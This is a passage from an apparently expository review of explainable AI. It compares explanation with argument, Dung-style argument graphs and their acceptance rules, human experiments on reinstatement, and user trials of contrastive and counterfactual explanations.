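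A single conversation can show that speakers use "because" in this way, but not how common this is, since the proportion would probably differ greatly between a quarrel and a cooking lesson.

### The same words can explain or argue

In the hot water example, the difference between explaining and arguing depends on what the listener already accepts. The textbook chapter *8 Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different* makes much the same distinction. People who explain a conclusion presume general agreement that it is true and describe how it came to be true, while people who argue for it presume that someone disagrees, or might, and give evidence.

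Some scholars doubt that explanation and argument are worth distinguishing. According to the chapter, Thomas wanted to drop the distinction because there were too many borderline cases. *A Plea For A Linguistic Distinction Between Explanation And Argument* (2014) points out that wording doesn't show which is which, since a word like "thus" can introduce the conclusion of an argument or appear in an explanation. It also notes that explanation is one type of argument on the deductive-nomological account, which long dominated the philosophy of science. On that account, scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature and the conditions at the time.

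The claim that people prefer argumentative explanations assumes that some explanations are not arguments. If every explanation were an argument, the claim would be trivial, because there would be no other kind.

The distinction also helps with the arthropod system, because "Because it has eight legs" can answer two different questions about the system's output. The first is why the system labelled image J a spider, which calls for an explanation because nobody doubts that it did. The second is whether the animal really is a spider, which calls for an argument because the entomologist may well doubt it.

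When a label is wrong, a correct explanation of it can be a bad argument for it. Suppose the system labels a beetle as a spider because it has counted two twigs as legs. "The system counted eight legs" correctly explains the label, but it is a bad argument that the animal is a spider. Methods like SHAP are designed to explain the label. So are the argument trees that Albini and colleagues built from neurons, even though the trees look like arguments about the animal. An entomologist who wants to know whether to accept the label needs reasons that she can check against the picture.

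### Rules for explaining and rules for arguing

Miller describes how the philosopher Douglas Walton modeled explanation as a formal dialogue, with rules for how it opens, proceeds and closes. In *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, Bex and Walton (2011) set out rules for both explaining and arguing in a single system. In their view, logic alone isn't enough to distinguish the two, because the difference lies in the context and the speaker's purpose. A speaker argues to convince someone and explains to help them understand.

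Their system keeps track of each participant's commitments, meaning the statements that the participant has made or accepted. The main differences are these:

| | Arguing | Explaining |
|---|---|---|
| When a participant may do it | The speaker is committed to the statement and the listener isn't | Both are committed to the statement |
| How the listener asks for it | By challenging the statement | By requesting an explanation |
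| What the listener can do next | Concede the statement or challenge the argument | Say whether she understands |

Under these rules, people may explain why Challenger exploded but may not argue that it did, because everyone already accepts this. They can still use arguments to support parts of the explanation, for example by citing the engineers' testimony as evidence that the seals were brittle.

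Confusing explanation with argument can lead people to reject good explanations. Suppose a bank manager asks Smith for a credit reference, and Smith names his friend Jones. When the manager asks for evidence that Jones can be trusted, Smith vouches for him. This argument is circular, so it doesn't show that Jones can be trusted. But an explanation can be circular and still correct if the process it describes is circular. Bex and Walton give the example of a diabetic whose weight gain raises his insulin, which makes him eat more and gain more weight.

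You often can't tell from a listener's question whether she wants an argument or an explanation. In another of Bex and Walton's examples, Allen wants the city council to protect some old warehouses because they are architecturally valuable. Beth asks, "Why are they so valuable?" She may doubt that they are, or she may agree and want to understand why. Bex and Walton suggest asking her. A program could do the same by offering separate buttons for "why did you choose this label?" and "how do you know it's right?"

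Walton was also concerned about people who say they understand when they don't. Asking them to repeat what they have heard is a poor test, since they may only have memorised it. Walton therefore added an examination, in which the explainer asks questions to find out whether the explainee has understood. For the arthropod system, this could mean asking the entomologist to predict the next label, which would test measured understanding. The explainee can also examine the explanation, probing it for inconsistencies until it holds up or fails.

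Miller thinks Walton's dialogues are closer to something a programmer could implement than Hilton's model or Antaki and Leudar's, but says they are idealised and don't cover every way a conversation can go. They are rules for how a dialogue should run, so they aren't evidence about which dialogues people prefer.

### Did reasoning evolve for arguing?

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning in general evolved to help people produce convincing arguments and evaluate other people's. Listeners often can't tell whether to trust a speaker, but they can protect themselves by checking the speaker's reasons.

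The theory explains why people mostly look for reasons that support what they already believe. This habit is a bad way to find the truth alone, but a good way to prepare one side of a debate if someone else prepares the other. Mercier and Sperber also point out that groups do much better than individuals on some logic puzzles. One is the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. When Moshman and Geil gave it to college students in 1998, about one in ten students working alone solved it, compared with about three quarters of the groups.

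*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche et al., 2016) tested the theory more directly. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong. So people seem to be lazy about checking their own arguments and more demanding with other people's. The figure excludes participants who recognised their own argument, and they may have reasoned differently.

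The psychologist Jonathan Evans objected to the theory in a commentary called *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*. People also reason when they have nobody to convince, such as when they plan ahead or imagine what might happen. But the theory could be wrong about why reasoning evolved and still be right that people examine other people's arguments carefully.

If it is right about that, it supports explanations in the form of arguments, though not for the usual reason. Careful listeners would accept good arguments and reject bad ones, rather than simply trust arguments more. The entomologist needs to do the same with the system's 90 right labels and ten wrong ones. Participants in Trouche's experiments could check an argument against the problem in front of them, much as the entomologist can look at the picture, but a rejected loan applicant usually can't check the bank's model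 this way.

### Explanations in place of evidence

Other experiments found people to be worse judges of arguments. *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning* (Brem and Rips, 1995) describes a study in which Deanna Kuhn asked people why children fail in school and how they would prove it. Some people replied by describing how a parent's lack of interest could lead to failure. This explanation may be true, but it isn't evidence that lack of interest actually causes failure. Kuhn called such answers pseudoevidence. Comparing children whose parents are involved with children whose parents aren't would provide genuine evidence. Only 66% of people with a college education and 29% of those without one gave genuine evidence on this question, although they said they knew the topic well.

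Brem and Rips suspected that Kuhn's participants might have told plausible stories because they lacked facts. They asked 20 people with at least two years of college for their opinions on 16 issues. They then asked half for the evidence they would use to convince someone, and the other half for the ideal evidence, imagining they had access to any information or technique they needed. The share of genuine evidence was 34.8% in the first group and 57.6% in the second.

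These percentages leave out answers that fitted neither category, including 35 in the second group that only appealed to an authority, such as a journal or an expert. If all answers are counted, the shares fall to about 29% and 42%, a smaller difference in the same direction. Many people evidently know what good evidence would look like but don't have it. Yet people in the two groups who gave a general causal story as evidence were about equally satisfied with it, at 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 7.

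In a second experiment, Brem and Rips wrote the evidence themselves and asked 24 students to rate its strength on a 7-point scale. Causal stories averaged 4.13 and genuine evidence 3.86. The difference wasn't statistically clear, so we can't say that the students preferred stories. But genuine evidence should have scored much higher, especially because it included field studies with random assignment. Each student saw only one piece of evidence per issue, which may have made it harder to notice what was missing. Brem and Rips concluded that people tend to overrate explanations when they know too little about a subject or can't think of an alternative.

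Users of AI systems are often in that position. Presenting an explanation as an argument could make this worse, because it would encourage someone who knows little about arthropods to treat a fact about the system as a reason to believe something about the animal.

### From what speakers do to what listeners need

Like Albini and colleagues, Čyras and colleagues cite Antaki and Leudar's conversation study in support of argumentative explanations. But the study is about how people explain things, and it supports the claim that people understand and trust arguments better only if the explanations speakers usually give are also the best ones for listeners.

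There are reasons to doubt this. Speakers back up their claims partly for their own sake, because they expect someone to object and don't want to look foolish. A listener who already agreed may gain nothing from it. People also offer explanations that fail to answer the question, as many of Kuhn's participants did when she asked for proof and they gave a story.

The assumption is more plausible for preference than for the other outcomes. Brem and Rips found that people readily produce causal stories and also rate them highly when others provide them, so people can like the same kind of explanation they offer. The result doesn't support the main claim, though, because the popular answers explained how a cause might produce its effect without giving evidence that it did. Neither experiment measured whether anyone understood the issue better afterwards.

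Trust also depends on who is speaking. Miller describes an experiment in which Dodd and Bradshaw gave people an account of a car accident from either a neutral bystander or the driver. People trusted the bystander more, and later remembered the bystander's false assumptions as facts even when they had observed the correct facts themselves. They didn't do this with the driver's assumptions. If an AI system seems neutral, users could accept its mistakes as facts, but it might instead seem to be defending its own decision.

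An argument can even backfire, because weak evidence for a conclusion can reduce people's belief in it. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) gives the example of a prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence. A juror may become less inclined to convict, reasoning that a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have presented it. If the arthropod system argued that the animal in image J was a spider because it had no stinger, the entomologist might likewise wonder why the system hadn't mentioned the legs. The same fact would be less likely to raise that suspicion in a table that lists every feature.

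Research that could test the assumption about listeners has developed slowly, partly because psychologists have mostly studied argument and explanation separately. The review *Argument and Explanation* tries to bring the two fields together and suggests what each could learn from the other.

The conversation study better supports a more modest proposal, that a system should be able to defend its explanation when someone challenges it. Miller notes that this doesn't require speech or text, since a user could challenge part of a picture by clicking on it. Speakers in a conversation can wait for an objection or judge from the listener's reaction whether one is coming, but the writer of a printed argument has to guess. The explanation of image J that answers the objection about the five visible eyes would help an entomologist who was worried about them, but one who hadn't noticed them would have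 no use for the objection or the reply.

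## Argument graphs and whether people reason as they prescribe

An entomologist who had noticed the five visible eyes would also want to know whether the reply is good enough to rescue the conclusion. Researchers in computational argumentation usually settle such questions with a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. It ignores the content of arguments and considers only which ones attack which. Here are three arguments about image J:

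- **A:** The animal has eight legs and no wings, so it is a spider.
- **B:** Only five eyes are visible and spiders have eight, so it isn't a spider.
- **C:** The other three eyes face away from the camera, so the number of visible eyes proves nothing.

C attacks B, and B attacks A, so the argument graph is a simple chain with two arrows.

Dung's theory identifies sets of arguments that a reasonable person could accept together. Such a set must be conflict-free, meaning that no argument in it attacks another. {A, C} is conflict-free, but {A, B} is not. A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. C defends A because it attacks B, A's only attacker.

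The most cautious way to choose a set is to start with the arguments that have no attackers, add whatever they defend, and repeat until there is nothing left to add. The result is the grounded extension. If $F(S)$ stands for all the arguments that a set $S$ defends, the steps for image J are

$$F(\emptyset) = \{C\}, \qquad F(\{C\}) = \{A, C\}, \qquad F(\{A, C\}) = \{A, C\}$$

C has no attackers, so it is accepted first. It defeats B, which makes A acceptable again, an effect researchers call reinstatement. In Dung's theory, reinstatement is complete, so A is as acceptable as it would be if nobody had mentioned the eyes.

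The arguments in a graph can represent decisions as well as opinions. Čyras and colleagues describe a scheduling program in which each argument stands for giving a particular job to a particular machine. If a schedule is inefficient, its set of arguments contains an attack, which shows the user which two jobs to swap.

### When the rules disagree

Suppose someone adds argument D, that the other three eyes face the camera but are too dark to see. C and D can't both be true, so they attack each other, and each also attacks B. Every argument now has an attacker, so the cautious procedure has no argument to accept first, and the grounded extension is empty. This seems too strict, since B fails whether the eyes are hidden or dark.

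The "preferred" rule selects the largest conflict-free sets that defend all their own members. In this case there are two, {A, C} and {A, D}. A belongs to both, so it is acceptable, while C and D remain undecided.

A third rule, CF2, also resolves some loops that the preferred rule cannot. For example, three replies to B might attack one another in a circle, with C attacking D, D attacking E and E attacking C. None of them can be defended without contradiction, so the preferred rule leaves everything undecided. CF2 does not require that defence. It picks as many arguments from the loop as it can without a conflict, which here means any one of the three. Whichever it picks removes B and restores A.

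| Graph | Grounded verdict on A | Preferred verdict on A | CF2 verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| C attacks B, which attacks A | accept | accept | accept |
| C and D attack each other, and both attack B | undecided | accept | accept |
| C, D and E attack in a circle, and all attack B | undecided | undecided | accept |

All three rules are mathematically sound, so "formally correct" only means correct under a particular rule. It also doesn't mean the arguments are true. If the camera had a full view of the animal's eyes, C would be false, but the graph would still restore A.

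### From a graph to a dialogue

A dispute tree presents a graph as a debate about one argument. A proponent puts forward that argument at the top of the tree. An opponent responds below it with every argument that attacks it, and the proponent places one reply below each attacker. The proponent wins under the grounded rule if every branch ends with an argument that the opponent can't attack.

The tree for image J has a single branch. The proponent claims that the animal is a spider, the opponent points to the five visible eyes, the proponent answers that the others face away from the camera, and the opponent has no further objection. A program can read the branch from top to bottom and present it to the user as a conversation. If argument D is in the graph, the opponent can answer C with D and the proponent can answer D with C forever, so the grounded rule doesn't give the proponent a win.

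A tree includes only arguments that bear on the one at the top, so it can be much smaller than the graph.

### Support and strength

Dung's original graphs have arrows only for attacks, and each argument is accepted or not. Later versions add arrows for support, as in the trees that Albini and colleagues extract from neural networks, and some also give each argument a strength between 0 and 1.

One rule for calculating strength is DF-QuAD. Every argument has a starting score $s$. The rule combines the strengths of its supporters, $v_1$ to $v_n$, into one number:

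$$p = 1 - (1 - v_1)(1 - v_2)\cdots(1 - v_n)$$

It combines the attackers into a number $c$ in the same way. The final strength is

$$\text{strength} = \begin{cases} s + (1 - s)(p - c) & \text{if } p \ge c \\ s - s\,(c - p) & \text{if } p < c \end{cases}$$

If the supporters are stronger, the argument moves from its starting score towards 1, and if the attackers are stronger, it moves towards 0.

In an example with invented numbers, the conclusion "image J is a spider" has a starting score of 0.5. The eight legs support it with a strength of 0.6, and the missing wings support it with a strength of 0.5. Their combined strength is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The five visible eyes attack the conclusion with a strength of 0.4. The conclusion's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4), or 0.7.

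The attacker's 0.4 can itself come from a calculation. Suppose the objection about the eyes started at 0.8, and the reply that the other eyes face away has a strength of 0.5. The reply then cuts the objection to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5, which is 0.4. This makes it possible to follow the conclusion through the whole debate:

| Arguments in the graph | Strength of "image J is a spider" |
|---|---|
| Legs and wings only | 0.9 |
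| Legs, wings and the objection | 0.5 |
| Legs, wings, the objection and the reply | 0.7 |

Under this rule, a conclusion recovers only partly unless the reply has a strength of 1. Dung's theory would restore it completely.

### An answered objection still costs something

Rahwan, a computer scientist, and co-authors were the first to check whether people reason as these graphs prescribe. For *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010), they approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other places in Dubai and had them read six sets of arguments. In one set, argument A was that the battery of Alex's car doesn't work, so the car will halt. B was that the battery was changed today, so it does work. C was that the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery. Participants rated A's conclusion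 from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true) after reading A alone, then A with B, then all three.

The average rating was 5.9 for A alone. It fell to 4.0 with the objection and rose to 5.2 with the reply. People therefore treated the reply as partly restoring the conclusion.

This might be because the replies were weak. When Rahwan and colleagues asked 18 other people about B's conclusion, the reply lowered their average rating only from 5.1 to 4.1, where 4 means "as false as true". They still thought the objection had about an even chance of being right, so full recovery would have been strange, and a rule like DF-QuAD would not predict it.

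The partial recovery itself appeared again in a larger experiment. In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen reused the six sets and added two. Among the 103 people who finished, the rating was 5.61 for A alone and 5.21 after the reply.

The cause is less certain. Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that hearing one objection leads people to think of others. If so, people who saw all three arguments from the start might be less affected, but a second group that saw them this way gave A's conclusion a similar rating of 5.12. A third group first read the general rules behind the arguments, such as the rule that a closed garage can't change a battery. Their ratings were higher before and after the objection, but fell by about the same amount.

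Another possibility is that people had a different graph in mind. "The battery is not working" and "the battery is working" contradict each other, so each could count as an attack on the other. If B and C attack each other, the grounded rule no longer accepts A. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, checked this with 27 students and 14 specialists in formal argumentation. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the specialists read the attacks as one-way, as Rahwan had, and most thought they went both ways.

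Rahwan and colleagues concluded from their results that a program trying to persuade people may do better not to raise an objection, even one it can answer. Leaving out objections would hinder an entomologist trying to catch the system's ten wrong labels, because hearing about the five eyes might make her look at the picture again.

### Which rule people follow

Rahwan and colleagues also tested the graph in which two replies contradict each other, with 47 new participants. The two conflicting replies restored A as much as a single reply did, which fits the preferred rule but not the grounded one. Participants found these problems slightly harder, rating their understanding at 4.0 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for the simple chain, although the graph had only four arguments.

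Cramer and Guillaume tested all three graphs from the table of verdicts on 130 students in Luxembourg. They chose arguments that people in their pilot studies had mostly read as intended. In one set, an old encyclopaedia classes amylase as an enzyme, a later article denies this, and two newer studies correct that article but disagree about what kind of enzyme amylase is. Each student marked every argument "accept", "reject" or "undecided", discussed the answers in a group of three to five, and then answered again alone.

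After the discussion, most students accepted A and C in the simple chain and rejected B, as every rule prescribes. When two replies conflicted, the preferred rule and CF2 matched the students' verdicts better than the grounded rule did. On the two arguments where the rules differ, the preferred rule and CF2 matched all the verdicts on scientific examples and 97.5% of those on mathematical ones, while the grounded rule matched almost none. For news reports, they matched 67.5% and the grounded rule matched 27.5%. Argument A in the news set claimed that Donald Trump had shot a lion, and some students may have rejected it because they found it implausible, regardless of which arguments attacked which.

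With three replies in a circle, CF2 matched 56% of the verdicts on A and B, and the other two rules matched 12%. The remaining 32% matched none of the three rules. Only 25 students saw this graph, and they all read the same set of arguments, so this is weak evidence for CF2.

The discussion brought students' answers closer to CF2. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, compared the same students' answers before and after it. CF2 matched 59.6% of their first verdicts and 72.4% of their last ones, where guessing would match a third. The easiest graph in the study was the simple chain, with three arguments and two attacks. Before the discussion, the 45 students who had this graph gave answers about A that weren't clearly different from an even split between "accept", "reject" and "undecided".

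Talking may have helped students notice what they had missed, but some may have just gone along with the majority. Guillaume and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

The results changed again with larger graphs. In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019), 61 students imagined looking for treasure on an island where some of the inhabitants lie. Each argument was a tip from an islander, who might also say that another islander was not to be trusted. With this story, the students had no outside knowledge to draw on and could see clearly which argument attacked which. They saw twelve graphs of three to eight arguments, each as both text and a picture, and again discussed their answers before giving final ones.

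This time the grounded rule and CF2 each matched about 75% of the verdicts. But 48 of the 60 arguments were undecided under the grounded rule, so a student who ticked "undecided" at any sign of doubt would agree with it most of the time. Twenty-two students seem to have done something like this. Another 27 took a more demanding approach, and CF2 matched about 80% of their verdicts. The other 12 often broke principles common to all the rules, such as the requirement to reject an argument if you accept one that attacks it. Cramer and Guillaume suspect that the harder task led more people to use "undecided" as a shortcut.

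A designer could respond by changing the rule to suit people. In *SCF2*, Cramer and van der Torre (2019) propose a new rule that satisfies two formal principles no earlier rule satisfied together, and they cite human verdicts as further support. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues are wary of basing rules on what people do. They point out that people are notoriously bad at reasoning about probability, yet nobody gives up probability theory for that reason. In an explanation, though, any mismatch between the rule and the user's reasoning is a problem, because a user who reaches a different verdict from the same graph will find the system's conclusion puzzling.

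### People see different arrows

We can learn little from these experiments about ordinary debates, where nobody has chosen the wording to make the attacks clear. For *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2017) wrote two dialogues about flu vaccines and collected 40 responses to each from people recruited online. At each of five steps, participants rated how much they agreed with every statement and said whether later statements were reasons for or against earlier ones.

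In the dialogue about vaccinating hospital staff, no more than half of the participants identified all the intended attacks at any step, and only 30% did at the last one. Seven of the 40 got them right at all five steps. The dialogue opened with the claim that hospital staff don't need flu shots, and the other speaker replied that shots would be good for them because they are exposed to the virus a lot. Eighteen people called the reply a reason against the claim, as intended, but another eighteen called it a reason for the claim. Polberg and Hunter attribute this to initial confusion about the task, since most people read the same pair correctly later.

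The students in Guillaume and colleagues' study did better, drawing about 80% of the intended attacks after their discussion. But that figure is for individual arrows, not whole graphs. Someone who reads each arrow correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, has only a 33% chance of reading five arrows correctly.

People also saw relations that a graph of attacks leaves out. In Dung's theory, an argument can help another only by attacking its attackers, as C helps A. Polberg and Hunter's participants marked many statements as direct reasons for others, and attacks on attackers couldn't account for all of these. They also used the full range of a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", instead of only accepting, rejecting or staying undecided. Both findings favour graphs with support and numerical strength, although they don't show that people combine strengths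 as DF-QuAD does.

Participants also relied on their own knowledge, and didn't always change their minds when they learned new, correct information. An entomologist who knows that a certain kind of spider has six eyes would judge the objection to image J differently from the system, for a reason that isn't in the system's graph.

### Text, picture or dialogue

A formally correct argument graph can therefore still be hard to follow. People can usually handle one objection and one reply if the wording is clear and they can talk it over. As graphs grow, people miss attacks or fall back on "undecided", and a picture doesn't necessarily prevent this. Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou (2023) describe graphs as "often easily digestible for humans" in *Clash of the Explainers*, but they didn't test this. Everyone in the treasure-hunt experiment had pictures, so we can't tell from it whether they would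 have done worse without them.

Guillaume and colleagues had students draw the attacks between arguments themselves before judging the arguments. CF2 matched 63.6% of the final verdicts when applied to each student's own drawing and 72.4% when applied to the graph the researchers intended. If the students had reasoned from their drawings, the drawings should have predicted their verdicts better than the researchers' graph, so the students evidently didn't use them to decide.

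In Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues' experiments, showing text one argument at a time made no clear difference to ratings. But more people gave up when all the arguments appeared at once (26% compared with 21%), which may mean this version was harder.

Dialogue looks more promising, but it depends on whether the person takes part. Polberg and Hunter's participants read a dialogue about flu between two other people and still misread how the statements were related. The students in Luxembourg improved after a discussion in which they could ask what someone meant or object to it. A conversation that a program generates from a dispute tree is closer to the flu dialogue, unless the user can interrupt to ask, for example, why five visible eyes should count against something being a spider.

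## User trials of contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation is usually a sentence or two long, so users don't have to work out which argument attacks which. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers tested contrastive and counterfactual explanations on people who used, or imagined using, robots, self-driving cars and decision aids. In most of these trials, the AI was a small model, a formula or the researchers' own simulation. The trials from before 2025 are therefore out of date as evidence about AI, but people's reactions to short texts have probably changed less.

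### How a foil filters a robot's reasons

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) develops a method for explaining belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs that choose actions using stored beliefs about the situation, goals (called desires) and plans they have adopted (called intentions). In the paper's example, an office agent has the goal of getting coffee and can get it in three places. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann's office has better coffee, but only if she is there. The shop has good coffee, but it is expensive. The agent fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen.

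If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the full answer contains six reasons. If they ask why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, only two remain:

| Reason | Why its own card? | Why its own card rather than a colleague's? |
|---|---|---|
| It had its own card | yes | yes |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | yes | yes |
| It had the goal of getting kitchen coffee | yes | – |
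| A staff card was available | yes | – |
| Ann was not in her office | yes | – |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | yes | – |

The last four reasons explain why the agent chose the kitchen, but not why it used its own card, since it would have gone there with a colleague's card too. The method finds the point where the plans for the fact and the foil diverge, and drops the reasons for any choice made before that point. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that they didn't surprise the person asking.

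How much this shortens the answer depends on the foil. Someone who asked why the agent fetched its card rather than going to the shop would get all six reasons, because those two plans diverge at the first choice. If nobody states a foil, the method keeps every reason that would help answer at least one possible foil, which in this example also means all six.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random sets of goals and plans to see how much the method usually shortens explanations. The typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons.

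### Pancakes and drones

Winikoff then tested whether people preferred the shorter answers. Of 161 people who responded online, 30 failed at least one attention check and another 27 gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104. They read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. One group read a full explanation of each action, another read a contrastive one and a third read none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions for all six scenarios.

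| Action | Reasons in the contrastive version | Main reasons only in the full version | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | the ingredients are at home | it hasn't collected them yet; its goal is to make pancakes | contrastive |
| Robot mixes by hand | it has no mixer | its goal is to make pancakes | contrastive |
| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | it has a spatula | the first side is ready | full |
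| Drone heads for the charging station | it isn't at the station | its battery is low | full |
| Drone hands over supplies | it is with the responder and holding undelivered supplies | its goal is to support the rescue; its battery isn't low | neither clearly |
| Drone heads for the depot | it has no supplies and isn't at the depot | the supplies are undelivered; its battery isn't low | people were split |

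People preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two. Those who had read only one type gave explanations of either type about the same quality rating in every scenario, and they didn't differ on whether the level of detail was right.

The result for the spatula may be due to an unexpected foil. The program explained why the robot used the spatula instead of tossing the pancake in the air, so it cited the spatula and left out that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that people may not have considered tossing the pancake a likely alternative. If they wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment instead of waiting, they needed to know that the first side was ready.

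The charging station explanation seems to have had the same problem, although the paper doesn't discuss it. This time the text stated its foil, which was that the drone could have charged its battery instead of moving towards the station. But the drone had just accepted a request to guide a responder, so people were more likely to wonder why it wasn't doing that. The reason was its low battery, which only the full version mentioned. So stating a foil doesn't help if people have a different one in mind. In the two scenarios where people preferred the contrastive version, it mostly left out goals that were already obvious.

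Participants given contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those given full explanations. On a five-point scale, the median trust rating was 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot, and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Another passage in the paper reverses the two medians for full explanations, but the contrastive medians are higher in both versions.

However, neither type clearly beat giving no explanation, which had medians of 3.33 and 3.5. In the spatula and charging station scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Contrastive explanations may have looked good mainly because the full ones did harm.

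Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. Some were also badly written. In the first scenario, the robot's explanation included three separate statements about collecting things. In the last two, the drone's full explanation cited a task to guide the responder, although its task was to deliver supplies. A better-written full explanation might have done as well as the contrastive one.

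The contrastive group also felt they understood the system better, but in only one of six scenarios. Even if the explanations made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time.

### What people prefer

Neither version in this trial was a table of feature scores, so the result doesn't directly test the headline claim. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) comes closer to doing so. In its interviews, clinicians compared feature scores, counterfactual explanations and rules, and tended to prefer the scores. One said "you don't need to be a professional" to understand them. Counterfactuals took more time but could give more in-depth insights. The clinicians also preferred visual explanations of any type, which may partly explain why they liked the scores.

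Other clinicians wanted an AI system to compare its suggestions with existing standards of care, according to a study by Jacobs and colleagues cited in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024). The two findings are compatible. A doctor probably has the standard treatment in mind already, so it makes a natural foil, but a counterfactual explanation may not mention it.

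*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports an experiment in which laypeople found counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones. The 177 participants read 16 decisions by an app, some about whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving and others about whether chemicals were safe to handle. One group read counterfactual explanations, such as that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. Another group read causal explanations with matching content, such as that Zoe was under the limit because she drank little.

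*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) found that people tended to prefer explanations of a robot's route that gave reasons and included every move. In the trial, 100 people looked at routes on three maps, each with seven kinds of explanation. For a single move, 46% preferred an explanation that said the move led to the shortest route, and 38% preferred a bare statement of the move. For a whole route, 57.7% preferred a list of every move, and 26.3% preferred a list of just the critical ones, where the choice affected the length of the route.

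Chen and colleagues' "contrastive" version gave the critical moves with reasons but never named an alternative move. It was no more popular than versions with only one of these elements. People may compare "the shortest route" with other routes in their heads, but this trial can't show whether naming an alternative helps.

### What people understand and learn

The participants who found counterfactuals more helpful didn't understand the app any better. When Celar and Byrne asked them to predict its decisions in 16 new cases, people did equally well after either type of explanation. They were right about 66% of the time for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, where guessing would give 50%. Warren and colleagues had earlier also found that counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust but not the accuracy of predictions.

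In a second experiment, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactuals made more accurate decisions overall. They did about 15 percentage points better in the safe cases but about 8 points worse in the dangerous ones.

Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations help more when they mention the bad outcome. A counterfactual mentions it when the real outcome was good ("would have been over the limit"), and a causal explanation mentions it when the real outcome was bad. But the same pattern would appear if counterfactuals made people more willing to drive. They would then be right more often in safe cases and wrong more often in dangerous ones, where errors are much worse for a drink-driving app.

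In two further experiments, with 370 people in total, every decision by the app was wrong, and counterfactuals then had no advantage in helpfulness or accuracy.

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, also found little practical benefit. People without diabetes imagined having type 1 diabetes and using a system that recommended insulin doses. Some read contrastive rules, for instance that the system recommended a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have recommended a normal dose above 30. Others read about two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had been correct and one in which different advice had been.

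The rules improved understanding slightly, but neither style led to better decisions than no explanation. Both styles were contrastive, so the trial doesn't show what contrast contributed. Van der Waa and colleagues think neither style improved decisions because both covered only a single decision and not the reasoning behind it. They also cite research by Lim and colleagues that counts against contrastive explanations, in which people understood a system better when it explained why it had done something than when it explained why it had not done what they expected.

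Miller's own group found a larger benefit. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of how confident a model was. In one example, the model predicted with 57.8% confidence that a service worker earned less than $50,000. A counterfactual table showed that its confidence would have been 42.1% if the person had been a skilled specialist and 30.1% if they had been a manager. In two experiments with 90 people each, participants picked which of three people the model would be most confident about. Those who saw counterfactual tables or charts did clearly better than those who saw no explanation.

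But the group without explanations saw only the three people's details and the model's prediction. The other groups could often look up the answer, or something close to it, in the table or chart. The result shows that relevant information helps people, but a plain list of what affects the model's confidence might have helped just as much.

The participants' comments also show how a few examples can mislead. Some people who saw counterfactual tables for numbered job levels assumed the model's confidence rose steadily with the level, but it peaked at level 2.

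### Learning from a likely mistake

The best evidence for contrast comes from a trial that Buçinca and colleagues presented at a conference in 2025. They measured whether people made better decisions later, without help. In each task, the 628 participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. They did five tasks alone, 14 with AI help, and five more alone, except for one group that did all 24 alone. The simulated AI gave wrong advice in four of the 14 tasks.

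In one task, the AI recommended pilates for Natalie, who was 62, not very active, and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. A one-sided explanation listed how pilates suited her fitness, her goals and her liking for indoor group activities. A contrastive explanation first stated that many people would choose resistance training, then focused on flexibility, where pilates is better.

To find such foils, the researchers trained a simple model on the choices of other laypeople. It predicted the wrong answer that people were most likely to give. Another group read contrasts with a random exercise, and a third chose an exercise first and then read a contrast with their own choice. The scores on the last five tasks, adjusted for how well people did on the first five, were:

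| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted wrong answer | 47% |

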